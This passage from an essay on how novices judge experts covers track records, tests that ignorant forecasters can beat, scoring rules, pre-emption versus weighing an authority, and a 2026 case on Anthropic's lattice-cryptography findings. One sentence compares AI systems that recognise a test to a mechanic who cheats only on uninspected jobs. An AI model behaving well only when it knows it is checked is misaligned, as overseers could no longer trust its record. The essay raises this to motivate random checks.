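Anderson's criteria are even harder to use in the fields that Nguyen, in a 2020 paper, calls cognitive islands, where only experts can recognize other experts. Outsiders have no test of their own, and no related field provides one. Moral judgment and taste in art are plausible examples. Surgery is not an island, because patients can see whether other patients got better.

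Novices on an island can fall into what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber, though he doesn't think they are helpless. For example, someone with poor taste picks critics who share it. Their advice makes the person's taste worse, which leads to an even poorer choice of critics.

### The proposal to give up

Levy thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice/expert problem. He agrees that Goldman's criteria pick out the right features and that people already use them, but he argues that people can only use them to extend the trust they already have. Two people can therefore check credentials carefully and still trust different people. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the professors they appoint, while someone who trusts a television channel that doubts climate change will trust the scientists it invites.

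He compares novices who judge between experts to epistemic trespassers, experts who pass judgment outside their own field. Philosophers generally regard trespassers as unreliable. If a physicist's opinion about viruses is suspect, a layperson's judgment that most virologists have succumbed to groupthink should be even more suspect.

Levy would rather change the environment so that the usual signs of reliability match actual reliability more closely. He compares this to commerce. When people began to buy from strangers, they could no longer rely on personal reputation, and regulation and trade associations partly replaced it.

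His argument is most convincing for disputes that have gone on for years because, as he says, people would already have used any criterion that could easily settle them. But nobody has spent years preparing to mislead the patient, and she may never have asked who owns the clinic. Evidence can also be useful to her without settling the question, since a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise her confidence from 50 to 67 percent.

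People can sometimes correct misplaced trust. If a man trusts both his doctor and a television channel, and they contradict each other about a vaccine, he has a reason to look more closely at both. Levy's conclusion is hardest to avoid for people whose trusted sources are all bad and all agree. He advises them to trust well, but admits that this advice may not be very useful.

*Misplaced trust in expertise* (2025) supports part of this diagnosis, arguing that many people with false beliefs about science did look for an expert but chose the wrong one. Scientific misconceptions are often blamed on a loss of public faith in experts, but 76 percent of US adults had at least a good level of confidence in scientists at the beginning of 2016, and 77 percent did in 2021.

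The paper describes three kinds of people whom a layperson might wrongly trust as experts. Fake experts lack the competence they claim, and trespassers are competent, but in another field. Rogue experts are competent in the right field but systematically give advice that the evidence doesn't support. The paper suggests that rogue experts may be the most dangerous, which is plausible because checking their credentials will reveal nothing wrong.

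Trusting an expert can be reasonable even when it leads to a false belief. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli observed what looked like straight lines on Mars. The lines were an illusion, but his interpretation was reasonable given the telescopes of the time, and so was believing him. Percival Lowell then claimed that the lines were strips of vegetation along irrigation ditches dug by intelligent aliens. Other astronomers recognized that he had no good grounds for this. A newspaper reader could not have refuted Lowell, but could have avoided sharing his mistake by checking what other astronomers thought.

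### The lattice-cryptography results

Late in 2026, the public had to decide what to believe about a discovery in cryptography. A large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so organizations are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist one. Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

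On November 30, Anthropic published results about lattices from its unreleased Claude models, including a new quantum attack. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that three independent researchers had confirmed the attack. Someone who read only that headline might have expected the new standards to fail.

The fullest public assessment came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers whose launch Otto had reported the day before in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026). According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than the best earlier attacks, which are already far out of reach. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations,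 a 302-digit number, to break the smallest versions of those standards.

A novice can follow part of this argument. The attack matters because enlarging each component of a lattice system would increase the system's security against quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the components at a fixed size and get more security by adding more of them. An attack can be a great improvement for very large components and still be useless at the size in use. The novice has to trust the estimate of how much computation the attack needs, which CIRG produced with help from AI models. Dialectical superiority doesn't help here because NPR and CIRG don't really disagree, since NPR also reported that the attack posed no immediate risk.

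Other experts agreed with CIRG. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) wrote for the security firm Trail of Bits that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets the US standards, announced on December 3 that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026).

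If CIRG, Ryan and NIST were as reliable as the surgeons in the table and fully independent, their agreement would raise a reader's confidence from 50 to 98 percent. If Ryan and NIST had only repeated CIRG's view, it would rise to 80 percent. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, but outsiders can't easily tell where. Ryan's article appeared a day after CIRG's statement, and NIST's brief announcement did not explain how it made its assessment. NPR's three researchers don't add much on this point. They confirmed that the attack exists, and being independent of Anthropic would not make them independent of CIRG.

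CIRG's credentials are easy to check. Its 21 listed members include researchers at Stanford, MIT and IBM. A reader who trusts these institutions will probably extend that trust to the panel, as Levy describes. But the members issued one joint statement, so it should not count as 21 separate opinions.

Their interests are harder to judge. NIST was defending its own standards. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a member of CIRG, helped design the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so he is unusually well qualified to assess the attack but also has a reason to hope it fails. Another member is affiliated with Duality Technologies. To know whether that matters, a reader would have to find out whether the company's products depend on lattices.

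But CIRG's recommendations do not look like an attempt to protect lattice cryptography. The panel said it was reasonable to expect the attack to improve soon, and it urged NIST to standardize systems based on other designs, even if they were less efficient. Anthropic, which had published attacks on two other cryptographic algorithms in July, might have gained more attention by exaggerating. Yet Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that the company saw no real-world risk to today's security. A novice can therefore be fairly confident that the published attack does not endanger current encryption.

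The same week, on December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed a second set of findings, which affect some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat, but they did not name the algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns against confusing these findings with the lattice results and notes that NIST's expression of confidence seems to cover only the latter.

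Soghoian collects what well-placed people have said about the undisclosed findings. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that the two main kinds of public-key encryption on the web were affected. The cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the government's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack a common type of elliptic curve without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was "broken", though he cautioned that cryptographers use this word differently from most people. Rob Joyce, a former National Security Agency official, thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

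These people have excellent credentials, but a novice can do little more with their statements than with a rumor. The evidence is secret, so outsiders can't examine the arguments. Prince's briefing and Schneier's source may go back to the same few people, in which case their reports count as little more than one report. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have had to promise secrecy, so the experts best able to correct a mistake can't do so in public.

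Organizations that use encryption can still act without knowing who is right. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, and NIST wants organizations to speed it up. How much to speed it up is harder to decide. Soghoian fears that a rushed migration will be expensive and could take down important systems, and whether that risk is worth taking depends largely on the undisclosed findings.

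## Track records, and tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

The last kind of evidence on Goldman's list, and perhaps the best, is an expert's track record. Novices can use it without having the expert's knowledge, because they can check some answers later, like the prediction of the 2130 eclipse in Santa Fe. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that the person has a way of knowing such things, without understanding what it is.

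Some track records are unlikely to be due to luck. Goldman points out that a doctor who prescribes the right drug has picked it from tens of thousands. A record of yes-or-no answers is weaker evidence. If a thousand people guess on ten such questions, at least one of them will probably get all ten right, and a novice who hears only about that person will be too impressed.

Once novices have identified a few experts by their records, they can reasonably place some trust in people those experts have trained. But novices often can't identify even those first few. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

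Many records also have gaps. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* deals with advisers whose advice people can check only if someone acts on it. A patient who turns down an operation never learns whether it would have worked. Forecasters may also choose when to speak. In *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, Smirnov and Starkov (2026) model an analyst who cares about his reputation and decides when to make a prediction. In their model, earlier predictions are more credible, but any prediction hurts the analyst's reputation in the short run, while silence gradually improves it.

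Novices can't assume that the media have checked pundits' track records for them. In an article for Project Syndicate, the psychologist Philip Tetlock contrasts the hope that competition weeds out bad pundits with the suspicion that the media would rather cater to popular prejudices.

### Calibration without knowledge

Experts can rarely make predictions as definite as an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. If a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, that day's weather can't prove her wrong, but a long record might. She is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when she gives a 30 percent chance, and likewise for every other probability she uses.

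Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote Tetlock's findings about ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65 percent chance to hopeful scenarios that happened only 15 percent of the time. Pessimists gave a 70 percent chance to bleak ones that happened 12 percent of the time. A novice who knows no economics can see from these figures that both groups were much too confident.

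Good calibration is much weaker evidence that a forecaster has skill than bad calibration is that they lack it. In a place where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day is calibrated, even if they know nothing about tomorrow's weather beyond how often it rains there.

A forecaster doesn't even need the almanac to be calibrated. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecasting method can be almost certain to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The forecaster must choose her forecasts partly at random. If she followed a fixed rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever she was about to say less than 50 percent and keep it dry otherwise, so her forecasts would be badly wrong every day. The opponent can't do this if he has to choose the weather before he knows the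 result of her random choice.

### The same problem with other tests

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) describes a test that looks more demanding than calibration. For example, a forecaster might have to give a probability for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days over the next ten days. She passes if she gave the sequence that occurs a higher probability than did a benchmark that treats all the sequences as equally likely.

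An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible, and share its probability equally among the other 1,023. She then gives each of those a slightly higher probability than the benchmark does. She fails only if the excluded sequence occurs, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024 whatever the weather does.

The tester could stop this trick by passing only forecasters who gave the actual sequence at least 20 times the probability that the benchmark gave it. Since probabilities can't add up to more than 1, no forecaster can give that much to more than 51 of the 1,024 sequences. If all the sequences are equally likely, any forecaster will therefore fail at least 95 percent of the time. But a true expert would also be certain to fail, because she would correctly say that the sequences are equally likely.

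Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that this dilemma is general. If a test gives its verdict by a fixed date and passes a true expert at least 95 percent of the time, whatever process produces the weather, then someone who knows nothing about the weather can randomize their forecasts so that they pass about 95 percent of the time, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days. This proof covered tests based only on the forecasts a person actually makes. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, extended the result to tests based on a forecaster's whole theory, including what she would have predicted if the weather had been different.

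The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and an opponent called Nature. Nature chooses the process that produces the weather, the forecaster chooses a theory, and the forecaster wins if her theory passes the test.

Suppose first that she knows how Nature will choose. Nature might toss a coin to decide between a wet climate and a dry one. The coin toss and the climate that follows form a single process, which gives every sequence of wet and dry days a probability. She can announce that process as her theory, and because the theory is true, she passes at least 95 percent of the time.

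Now suppose she must choose without knowing anything about Nature's choice. By the minimax theorem, a player in a game like this loses essentially nothing by committing to a strategy first, as long as she can randomize. So there must be one way of randomizing over theories that wins about 95 percent of the time, whatever Nature does.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The test passes true experts whatever the process is. Otherwise announcing the truth might not be enough.
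- The forecaster may announce any mixture of the theories that the tester permits.
- The verdict comes by a fixed date, which ensures that the minimax theorem applies.
- The forecaster knows the test and can randomize.
- She can carry out the necessary calculations. The proof shows that a winning strategy exists, but it doesn't provide a quick way to find one.

### Ways around the theorem

Removing the deadline helps only in principle. Some tests without one cannot be beaten forever, but Olszewski and Sandroni showed that an ignorant forecaster can pick any date in advance and probably avoid rejection until then. Keeping the test secret also offers limited protection, because a forecaster who knows how the tester randomly chooses between tests can treat the whole lottery as a single test and prepare for that. But Olszewski and Sandroni give an example in which she can't prepare for every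 possible test at once.

A more promising approach is to rule out some theories in advance. Olszewski and Sandroni exclude theories whose forecasts stay too close to 50 percent, and pass any other theory only if it makes the observed weather much more probable than coin tosses would. With enough data, a true expert will probably pass. An ignorant forecaster can no longer count on passing, because however she randomizes, there is at least one permitted process under which she will probably fail.

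Pomatto worked out exactly which restrictions make a good test possible. The tester must be able to mix the permitted theories into one that is very different from each of them, so that the mixture itself is not permitted. This is possible, for example, if the permitted theories are those in which tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. But the tester may wrongly exclude the true theory, and would then reject a true expert without testing their forecasts.

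Eclipse predictions fall outside the theorem for a similar reason. A test that passes only people who can name the day of a rare event would fail an honest expert on recessions, who can only give probabilities. The test works for astronomers because novices already have reason to think that eclipses are predictable. Track records are therefore most convincing in fields where real experts can make definite predictions that would surprise everyone else.

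The tester can also compare two forecasters. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008), Feinberg and Stewart propose looking at the days on which one forecaster says 40 percent and the other says 30. It can't rain on both 40 and 30 percent of those days, so if there are enough of them, at least one forecaster will be wrong. A true expert is certain to pass this test in the long run, whatever any rival does, and an ignorant rival fails it under all but a small class of processes. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that a simple comparative test can identify the informed expert within a fixed time, to any desired precision.

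Comparing forecasters works because one of them knows which process generates the outcomes. The other can predict using a mixture of all the possible processes, but will do worse than the one who knows the actual process. If neither is informed, the comparison may select a lucky or clever impostor. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter test that several false experts can't all manipulate at once, but it also rejects some true experts.

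Limited computing power may also hinder ignorant forecasters. Fortnow and Vohra constructed a fast test in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009) that such a forecaster can pass only if she can solve very hard computational problems. In one version, the data consist of large numbers followed by their factors, so faking knowledge of the process would require factoring the numbers. But according to *Expressible inspections* (2013), researchers have found a reasonably fast way for an ignorant forecaster to pass every calibration test.

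Finally, Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, showed that a tester who starts with her own probabilities for the processes that might generate the data can usually tell informed experts from ignorant ones. The test does reject true experts in cases where she needs them least, since she would soon have learned the right probabilities from the data herself.

### Scoring forecasts

A novice can compare two forecasters by scoring their records. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster can expect her best score if she states the probability she believes.

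In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) recommend testing experts by this score because it is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures how far each forecast is from the actual frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster gave it. The refinement score measures how mixed the weather was on days with the same forecast, so it is low if she separates wet days from dry ones well.

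Suppose it rains on 60 of 200 days. A skilled forecaster picks out 50 days as likely to be wet. It rains on 45 of those days and on only 15 of the other 150.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the 50 days | Forecast for the other 150 | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled but calibrated | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Skilled and calibrated | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
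| Skilled but too cautious | 70% | 30% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The cautious forecaster is badly calibrated, but she is much more useful than the person who says 30 percent every day. A novice who has followed her for a while can even correct her forecasts, by reading "70 percent" as 90 percent. Foster and Hart proved that replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast lowers the Brier score, in the long run, by the full amount of the calibration score. That would bring hers down from 0.13 to about 0.09.

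No particular Brier score shows that someone is an expert. If rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss, even a perfect expert can't expect a score better than 0.25. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, anyone can score about 0.01 by always saying 1 percent. Scores are only comparable between people who forecast the same events. Foster and Vohra note in their survey that proper scoring rules are good for comparing forecasters but can't establish that any of them knows the true probabilities.

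### From questions that can be checked to questions that cannot

Novices often look at a source's track record because they can't check its answer to a question. They then have to assume the source is about as reliable on that question as on the ones in the record, which the record alone can't show.

Foster and Vohra connect the testing theorems with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He called a thing "grue" if people have observed it to be green before a certain date, or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone don't explain why we expect the next one to be green. Similarly, a perfect record on checkable questions is equally likely whether a source is always reliable or reliable only on those questions, so the likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is 1. If a novice initially thinks the first is nine times as likely as the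 second, a thousand correct answers will leave the odds at 9 to 1.

Risk analysts face this problem when they combine experts' estimates. Some also ask the experts questions with known answers and give more weight to the experts who do well. The quantities the analysts care about often won't be known in time to test this method, so they hold back some of the known answers and check whether performance on the other questions predicts performance on these. This shows that skill carries over from one checkable question to another, which is encouraging but doesn't settle whether it carries over to questions that can't be checked in time.

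A track record is less likely to carry over to questions of a different kind. The blog post *The General Factor Of Correctness (2015)* suggests, half jokingly, finding economists who believed that people reached the Americas before the Clovis culture when that was still a fringe view, and then taking their investment advice. Good judgment may well help in both fields, but an economist could also have been right about Clovis because he likes unpopular ideas. Even within one field, experts may do better on questions that get answered, because they can learn from their mistakes. A doctor soon finds out whether a drug has lowered a patient's blood pressure, but she may never find out whether it prevented a stroke.

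Higher stakes can also make a good record misleading. A dishonest adviser may handle small sums faithfully for years so that a client will trust him with a pension. Some records leave out the rare disasters that matter most. Foster and Vohra describe how fund managers can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding the risk of a very large loss. A fund with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year has about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten years, so ten good years are only weak evidence that a fund is safe.

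A good track record is weakest as evidence when the source knows which answers someone will check. Suppose a mechanic bills for unnecessary work on one job in ten. If he knows which jobs an inspector will examine, he can do those honestly and keep a perfect record. AI systems that can recognize a test raise the same problem. If the inspector instead picks 50 finished jobs at random, the chance that all 50 were billed honestly is about half a percent. Each check may be expensive, but the inspector can learn about the rest from a small random sample.

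Random checks work only if the inspector could have checked any of the jobs. If the mechanic knows that nobody can inspect a certain kind of repair, his record on other repairs is little evidence of how he behaves on that kind. A customer would do better to consider what he gains by cheating.

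## Following an authority or following an argument

Suppose the patient with back pain finds a surgeon with an excellent record, who advises her not to have the operation. That evening she reads a long article arguing that operations like this one work well and that surgeons are too cautious about them. She can't find anything wrong with the article. The surgeon's advice is indirect evidence and the article seems to offer direct evidence, so she has to decide which to follow.

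### Letting the authority decide

On the pre-emption view, she should set the article aside. The philosopher Joseph Raz developed this view for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski adapted it to belief. Zagzebski thinks that once someone recognizes an authority on a subject, the authority's belief should replace that person's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. She compares this to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority still knows that he is late for work, but he doesn't weigh this against the light.

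Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, criticizes the main argument for the view, which she calls the Track Record Argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. The authority is right about questions of this kind more often than I am.
2. If I weigh my judgment against the authority's, mine will sometimes win, even if I give the authority's extra weight.
3. When mine wins, I will make mistakes at my own rate, which is higher than the authority's.
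4. I will therefore be right less often than if I had followed the authority every time.
5. I want to be right as often as possible, so I should let the authority's judgment replace mine.

Suppose that out of 100 yes-or-no questions about backs, the surgeon gets 90 right and the patient gets 60 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 42 questions, and he will be right about 36 of them. If she overrules him on a random third of their disagreements, she will lose 12 right answers and gain 2. She will get 80 right, instead of the 90 she would have got by copying him.

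Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats predict whether a light will flash green or red. If the light flashes green 75 percent of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People choose green about 75 percent of the time, so if they can't tell which flashes will be red, they are right only 62.5 percent of the time.

Lackey replies that the patient could follow the surgeon every time without setting her own reasons aside, as long as she gives his opinion enough weight. The example supports Lackey. The surgeon's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 9, and the patient's has 1.5. If the patient starts at even odds and they disagree, the evidence favors his answer by 6 to 1, so she should accept it with 86 percent confidence. If they agree, she should be 93 percent confident. Weighing the evidence correctly gives her the same answers as pre-emption,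 and it also lets her be less confident when they disagree. She does worse only if she gives her own opinion too much weight.

Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, defends pre-emption and objects that a novice can't simply give an authority enough weight for the authority's view to prevail. He imagines an authority who thinks a claim is 55 percent likely and a layperson who thinks it is 10 percent likely. If she considers the authority twice as trustworthy as herself and averages their estimates accordingly, she arrives at 40 percent and still disbelieves the claim. But someone who knows that her judgment is poor shouldn't have started out so sure that the claim was false.

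Lackey also thinks that some policies would do better than following the authority every time, such as making an exception when his claim is highly doubtful. Zagzebski allows for something like this. If a doctor told a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient could stop regarding him as an authority. Lackey points out that the patient has to use the background knowledge she was supposed to set aside to see that this advice is absurd.

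On yes-or-no questions, exceptions improve the patient's score only if she is right more than half the time when she makes them. She would surely be right about the pills. But Grundmann argues that true claims often seem absurd to laypeople. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors. After a contestant chooses a door, the host opens another, which he knows has no car behind it, and offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from one-third to two-thirds, yet about 85 percent of people stay with their first choice. Grundmann accepts that whether Lackey's exceptions would help is an empirical question.

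### What the authority has already considered

Grundmann's second argument doesn't depend on track records. When someone asks for the sum of 175,998 and 22,453, Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic, answers 198,451 within seconds. A slower person who works it out and gets the same result has learned nothing new, and one who gets a different result has probably made a mistake. Grundmann thinks a novice is usually in the slower person's position, because she can expect an authority to have already considered all the relevant reasons she has.

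A surgeon's advice often already takes into account what a patient has read, but it may not take into account what she knows about herself. If he doesn't know that her pain began after a fall, she has a reason that his advice doesn't reflect. She can tell him about the fall and ask whether he has seen the studies in the article she read.

Grundmann's version of pre-emption excludes only reasons that belong to the authority's field, so a layperson may still consider the authority's credentials, his interests and what his colleagues think of him. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a distinguished molecular biologist who denied that a virus causes AIDS. A layperson could reject this claim without knowing any virology, because other researchers had examined Duesberg's arguments and overwhelmingly rejected them.

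This helps less when a whole community is wrong. Lackey objects that someone raised among white supremacists might conscientiously judge the group's teachings more reliable than her own thinking, and that the pre-emption view would then make it rational for her to accept them. Grundmann concedes that his view can't guarantee an escape from such a group, or from corrupt science such as Soviet biology under Stalin, when official doctrine rejected genetics. But he doubts that many laypeople would escape by relying on their own reasoning.

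Lackey would treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions as evidence, as jurors do when expert witnesses disagree. An adviser should be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on the word of a competent colleague. The oncologist may know that the diagnosis is right, but she hasn't seen the test results and can't explain it.

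Lackey adds that novices who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell who explains things clearly and listens well. These are good qualities in an adviser but weak evidence that the adviser is right. Dr. Fox's audiences thought he was well organized, and Nguyen's manipulator can seem clear more easily than an honest teacher can.

### Is it better to think for oneself?

Huemer (2005), in *Is critical thinking epistemically responsible?*, asks whether ordinary people should try to evaluate the arguments in public controversies themselves, adopt the view of most experts, or suspend judgment. In his analogy, someone who could use only one of two measuring devices would choose an 80 percent accurate device over a 60 percent accurate one, even if the less accurate device was her own eyes. When experts agree, a layperson who thinks the issue through will reach either their answer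 or one that is probably wrong. When experts disagree, she is unlikely to settle what they couldn't, so Huemer advises her to suspend judgment.

He illustrates this with a sincere undergraduate who has passed a course in critical thinking. The student studies a difficult question in moral philosophy and tells his professor his conclusion. The professor would not adopt it just because the student had reached it. But if the student's methods are too unreliable for the professor to trust the conclusion, it is hard to see why the student should trust it.

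Huemer rejects the compromise of weighing one's own assessment together with the experts' because people tend to give their own too much weight. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues gives him some support, since participants who overruled a language model were right slightly less often than the model was on the same questions. Huemer accepts that people have to think for themselves about personal decisions that no expert has studied, and that they may do better than experts who are too biased to assess the arguments properly.

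Vaidya (2013) replies that no one can rationally accept a claim without at least minimal critical thinking. This seems right, since a person who defers still has to decide whom to trust. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) discusses the same tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. But the patient may be much better at finding out how a surgeon's earlier patients fared than at reading a scan, so she can reasonably think for herself about the surgeon's record and defer on the scan.

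### When the argument makes its author irrelevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, gives arguments a much larger role in his 2007 blog post *Argument Screens Off Authority*. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, a listener should be more inclined to believe the geologist. But if both then give full technical arguments that are equally good, and their references check out, Yudkowsky thinks it hardly matters which of them is the geologist.

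He explains this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night:

Night → sprinkler running → slippery sidewalk

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a sprinkler is running at night, and a 90 percent chance that the sidewalk is slippery when the sprinkler is running. If nothing else makes the sidewalk slippery, someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance that it is slippery at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90 percent, whether or not it is night, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. In probability theory, knowing that the sprinkler is running is said to screen off the information that it is night.

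Arguments and experts form a similar chain:

Truth of the claim → evidence and arguments → expert's belief

An expert's belief is informative because it suggests that there are good arguments for the claim. Once a listener knows how good those arguments are, the expert's belief adds nothing:

P(claim is true | arguments and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | arguments)

The listener has to be able to assess the arguments. Otherwise, Yudkowsky says, they are "just impressive noises". How good the article's argument seems to the patient depends on the writer's skill as well as the quality of the argument. The surgeon's opinion of the article would still be useful because he could notice flaws she would miss.

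Yudkowsky admits that even capable listeners can't completely do without authority. Experts are more likely to know about counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and judging some steps may take decades of experience. But when a listener can check every step, the speaker's reputation no longer matters. When Yudkowsky found a minor error in a book by E. T. Jaynes, an authority on probability, he could trust the algebra over Jaynes.

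Grundmann's argument about Bryan relies on the same principle. If an authority has already taken all of a novice's reasons into account, the authority's opinion screens off those reasons. The patient's reading of the article would screen off the surgeon's opinion only if she could assess the evidence as well as he can.

### What being convinced is worth

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky as a young man. Velikovsky proposed a radically different history of the ancient world, and Alexander found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which won him back. He stopped going back and forth after reading other fringe authors, who each made an apparently overwhelming case but contradicted one another, for instance by tracing the story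 of Noah's flood to entirely different events. Alexander decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would accept what professors of archaeology believed.

His reasoning has four steps:

1. In some fields, false arguments sound just as convincing to me as true ones.
2. In those fields, the fact that an argument convinces me therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.
3. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change my beliefs.
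4. I should therefore keep my earlier beliefs in those fields, however convincing an argument sounds.

Only the first step depends on more than probability theory. False arguments about ancient history often convinced Alexander, but true ones might have convinced him more often. If they did, even by a small margin, then his being convinced was some evidence that an argument was true.

Suppose the patient thinks a claim is 50 percent likely before she hears someone argue for it. If the speaker would convince her 90 percent of the time when right and 30 percent of the time when wrong, then her confidence after noticing that she is convinced should be:

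(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75 percent

| Persuader | Convinces her when right | Convinces her when wrong | Likelihood ratio of being convinced | Confidence if convinced | Confidence if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Highly skilled | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% | 17% |

The argument may make her feel certain in both cases, but she should be much less confident than she feels. The highly skilled persuader should barely change her beliefs, even though he is also better at defending true claims. If a persuader convinces her of false claims 95 percent of the time, then even if he convinces her of every true one, he is only about 1.05 times as likely to convince her of a true claim as of a false one. If she started at 50 percent confidence, being convinced should raise it to at most 51.3 percent.

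The better persuaders are at defending false claims, the less we can infer from their success about whether a claim is true. If skill helped only with true claims, their success would become stronger evidence as they became more skilled. It therefore matters whether persuaders do better when their claims are true.

If a skilled persuader fails to convince the patient, she has stronger evidence against his claim than if a less skilled one had failed, because he rarely fails when he is right. *Biased information as anti-information* makes a related point about speakers who select what they present. If a listener expects the best available argument and hears only a weak one, she can reasonably become less confident in the claim.

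The patient had heard from her surgeon before she read the article. If she started at even odds and he is right 90 percent of the time, his advice against the operation leaves a 10 percent chance that it would help. A convincing article by the ordinary persuader should raise this chance to 25 percent, but one by the highly skilled persuader should leave it at about 10 percent. To raise it above 50 percent, the article would need a likelihood ratio above 9. For example, a writer who convinces her of 90 percent of true claims would have to convince her of less than 10 percent of false ones. The article should move her even less if the surgeon has already considered its evidence and rejected it.

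### The price of not listening

Suppose the patient hears arguments for 100 claims, half of them true, and has no other evidence. If she ignores the arguments and guesses, she will get about 50 right. If she accepts the ordinary persuader's claims when he convinces her and rejects them when he doesn't, she will get 80 right. If she does the same with the highly skilled persuader, she will get only 52 right. Following the arguments therefore helps her a lot when she has some ability to judge them, but very little when she has almost none.

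Alexander acknowledges that people who ignore arguments miss some important truths. He thinks people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to fall for theories like Velikovsky's, but only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and distrusts it mainly in fields where he knows little and arguments are notoriously deceptive. But he thinks most people should almost never act on arguments for strange conclusions. He offers no measurements to support this.

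Someone who ignores arguments also depends heavily on whoever she trusted first. Alexander notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. A person who grew up in one of those circles and rejected every weird-sounding claim would go on believing in astrology. Alexander had good reasons to trust archaeologists, but his policy would make it just as hard for someone to stop trusting a badly chosen authority.

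It can also be an excuse for dogmatism, since anyone losing an argument can say that the other side is too clever. If the patient distrusts technical articles because she can't assess them, she should also distrust the ones that support her view. Alexander goes too far when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that a convincing argument about the early Bronze Age was right, because a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave a 10 percent chance at 10 percent rather than reduce it to zero.

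Doctors have a better way to handle arguments they can't judge. Alexander describes how they ignore exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated them and specialist organizations have reviewed the results. New evidence can still change what doctors do, but only after people who can assess it have done so. The patient can do something similar on a small scale by showing the article to a second surgeon.

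### Avoiding the argument altogether

Alexander would rather not hear such arguments, though he will nod along if someone insists. Millar goes further in *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity* and thinks that when scientists clearly agree on an issue, laypeople have an obligation to avoid unnecessary exposure to articles, lectures and videos that reject the consensus. Such material is more likely to contain falsehoods, and laypeople often don't know enough to recognize them. Corrections undo only part of the damage, and readers can find most of the truths in it elsewhere. Millar exempts experts because they can spot the mistakes and might learn something.

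Millar cites a study by Henkel and Mattson in which people read some statements three times over two weeks. They judged these statements to be probably or certainly true almost 70 percent of the time, even though they had been told the source was unreliable. Porter and Wood found that the benefits of correcting false information were often no longer detectable after three days.

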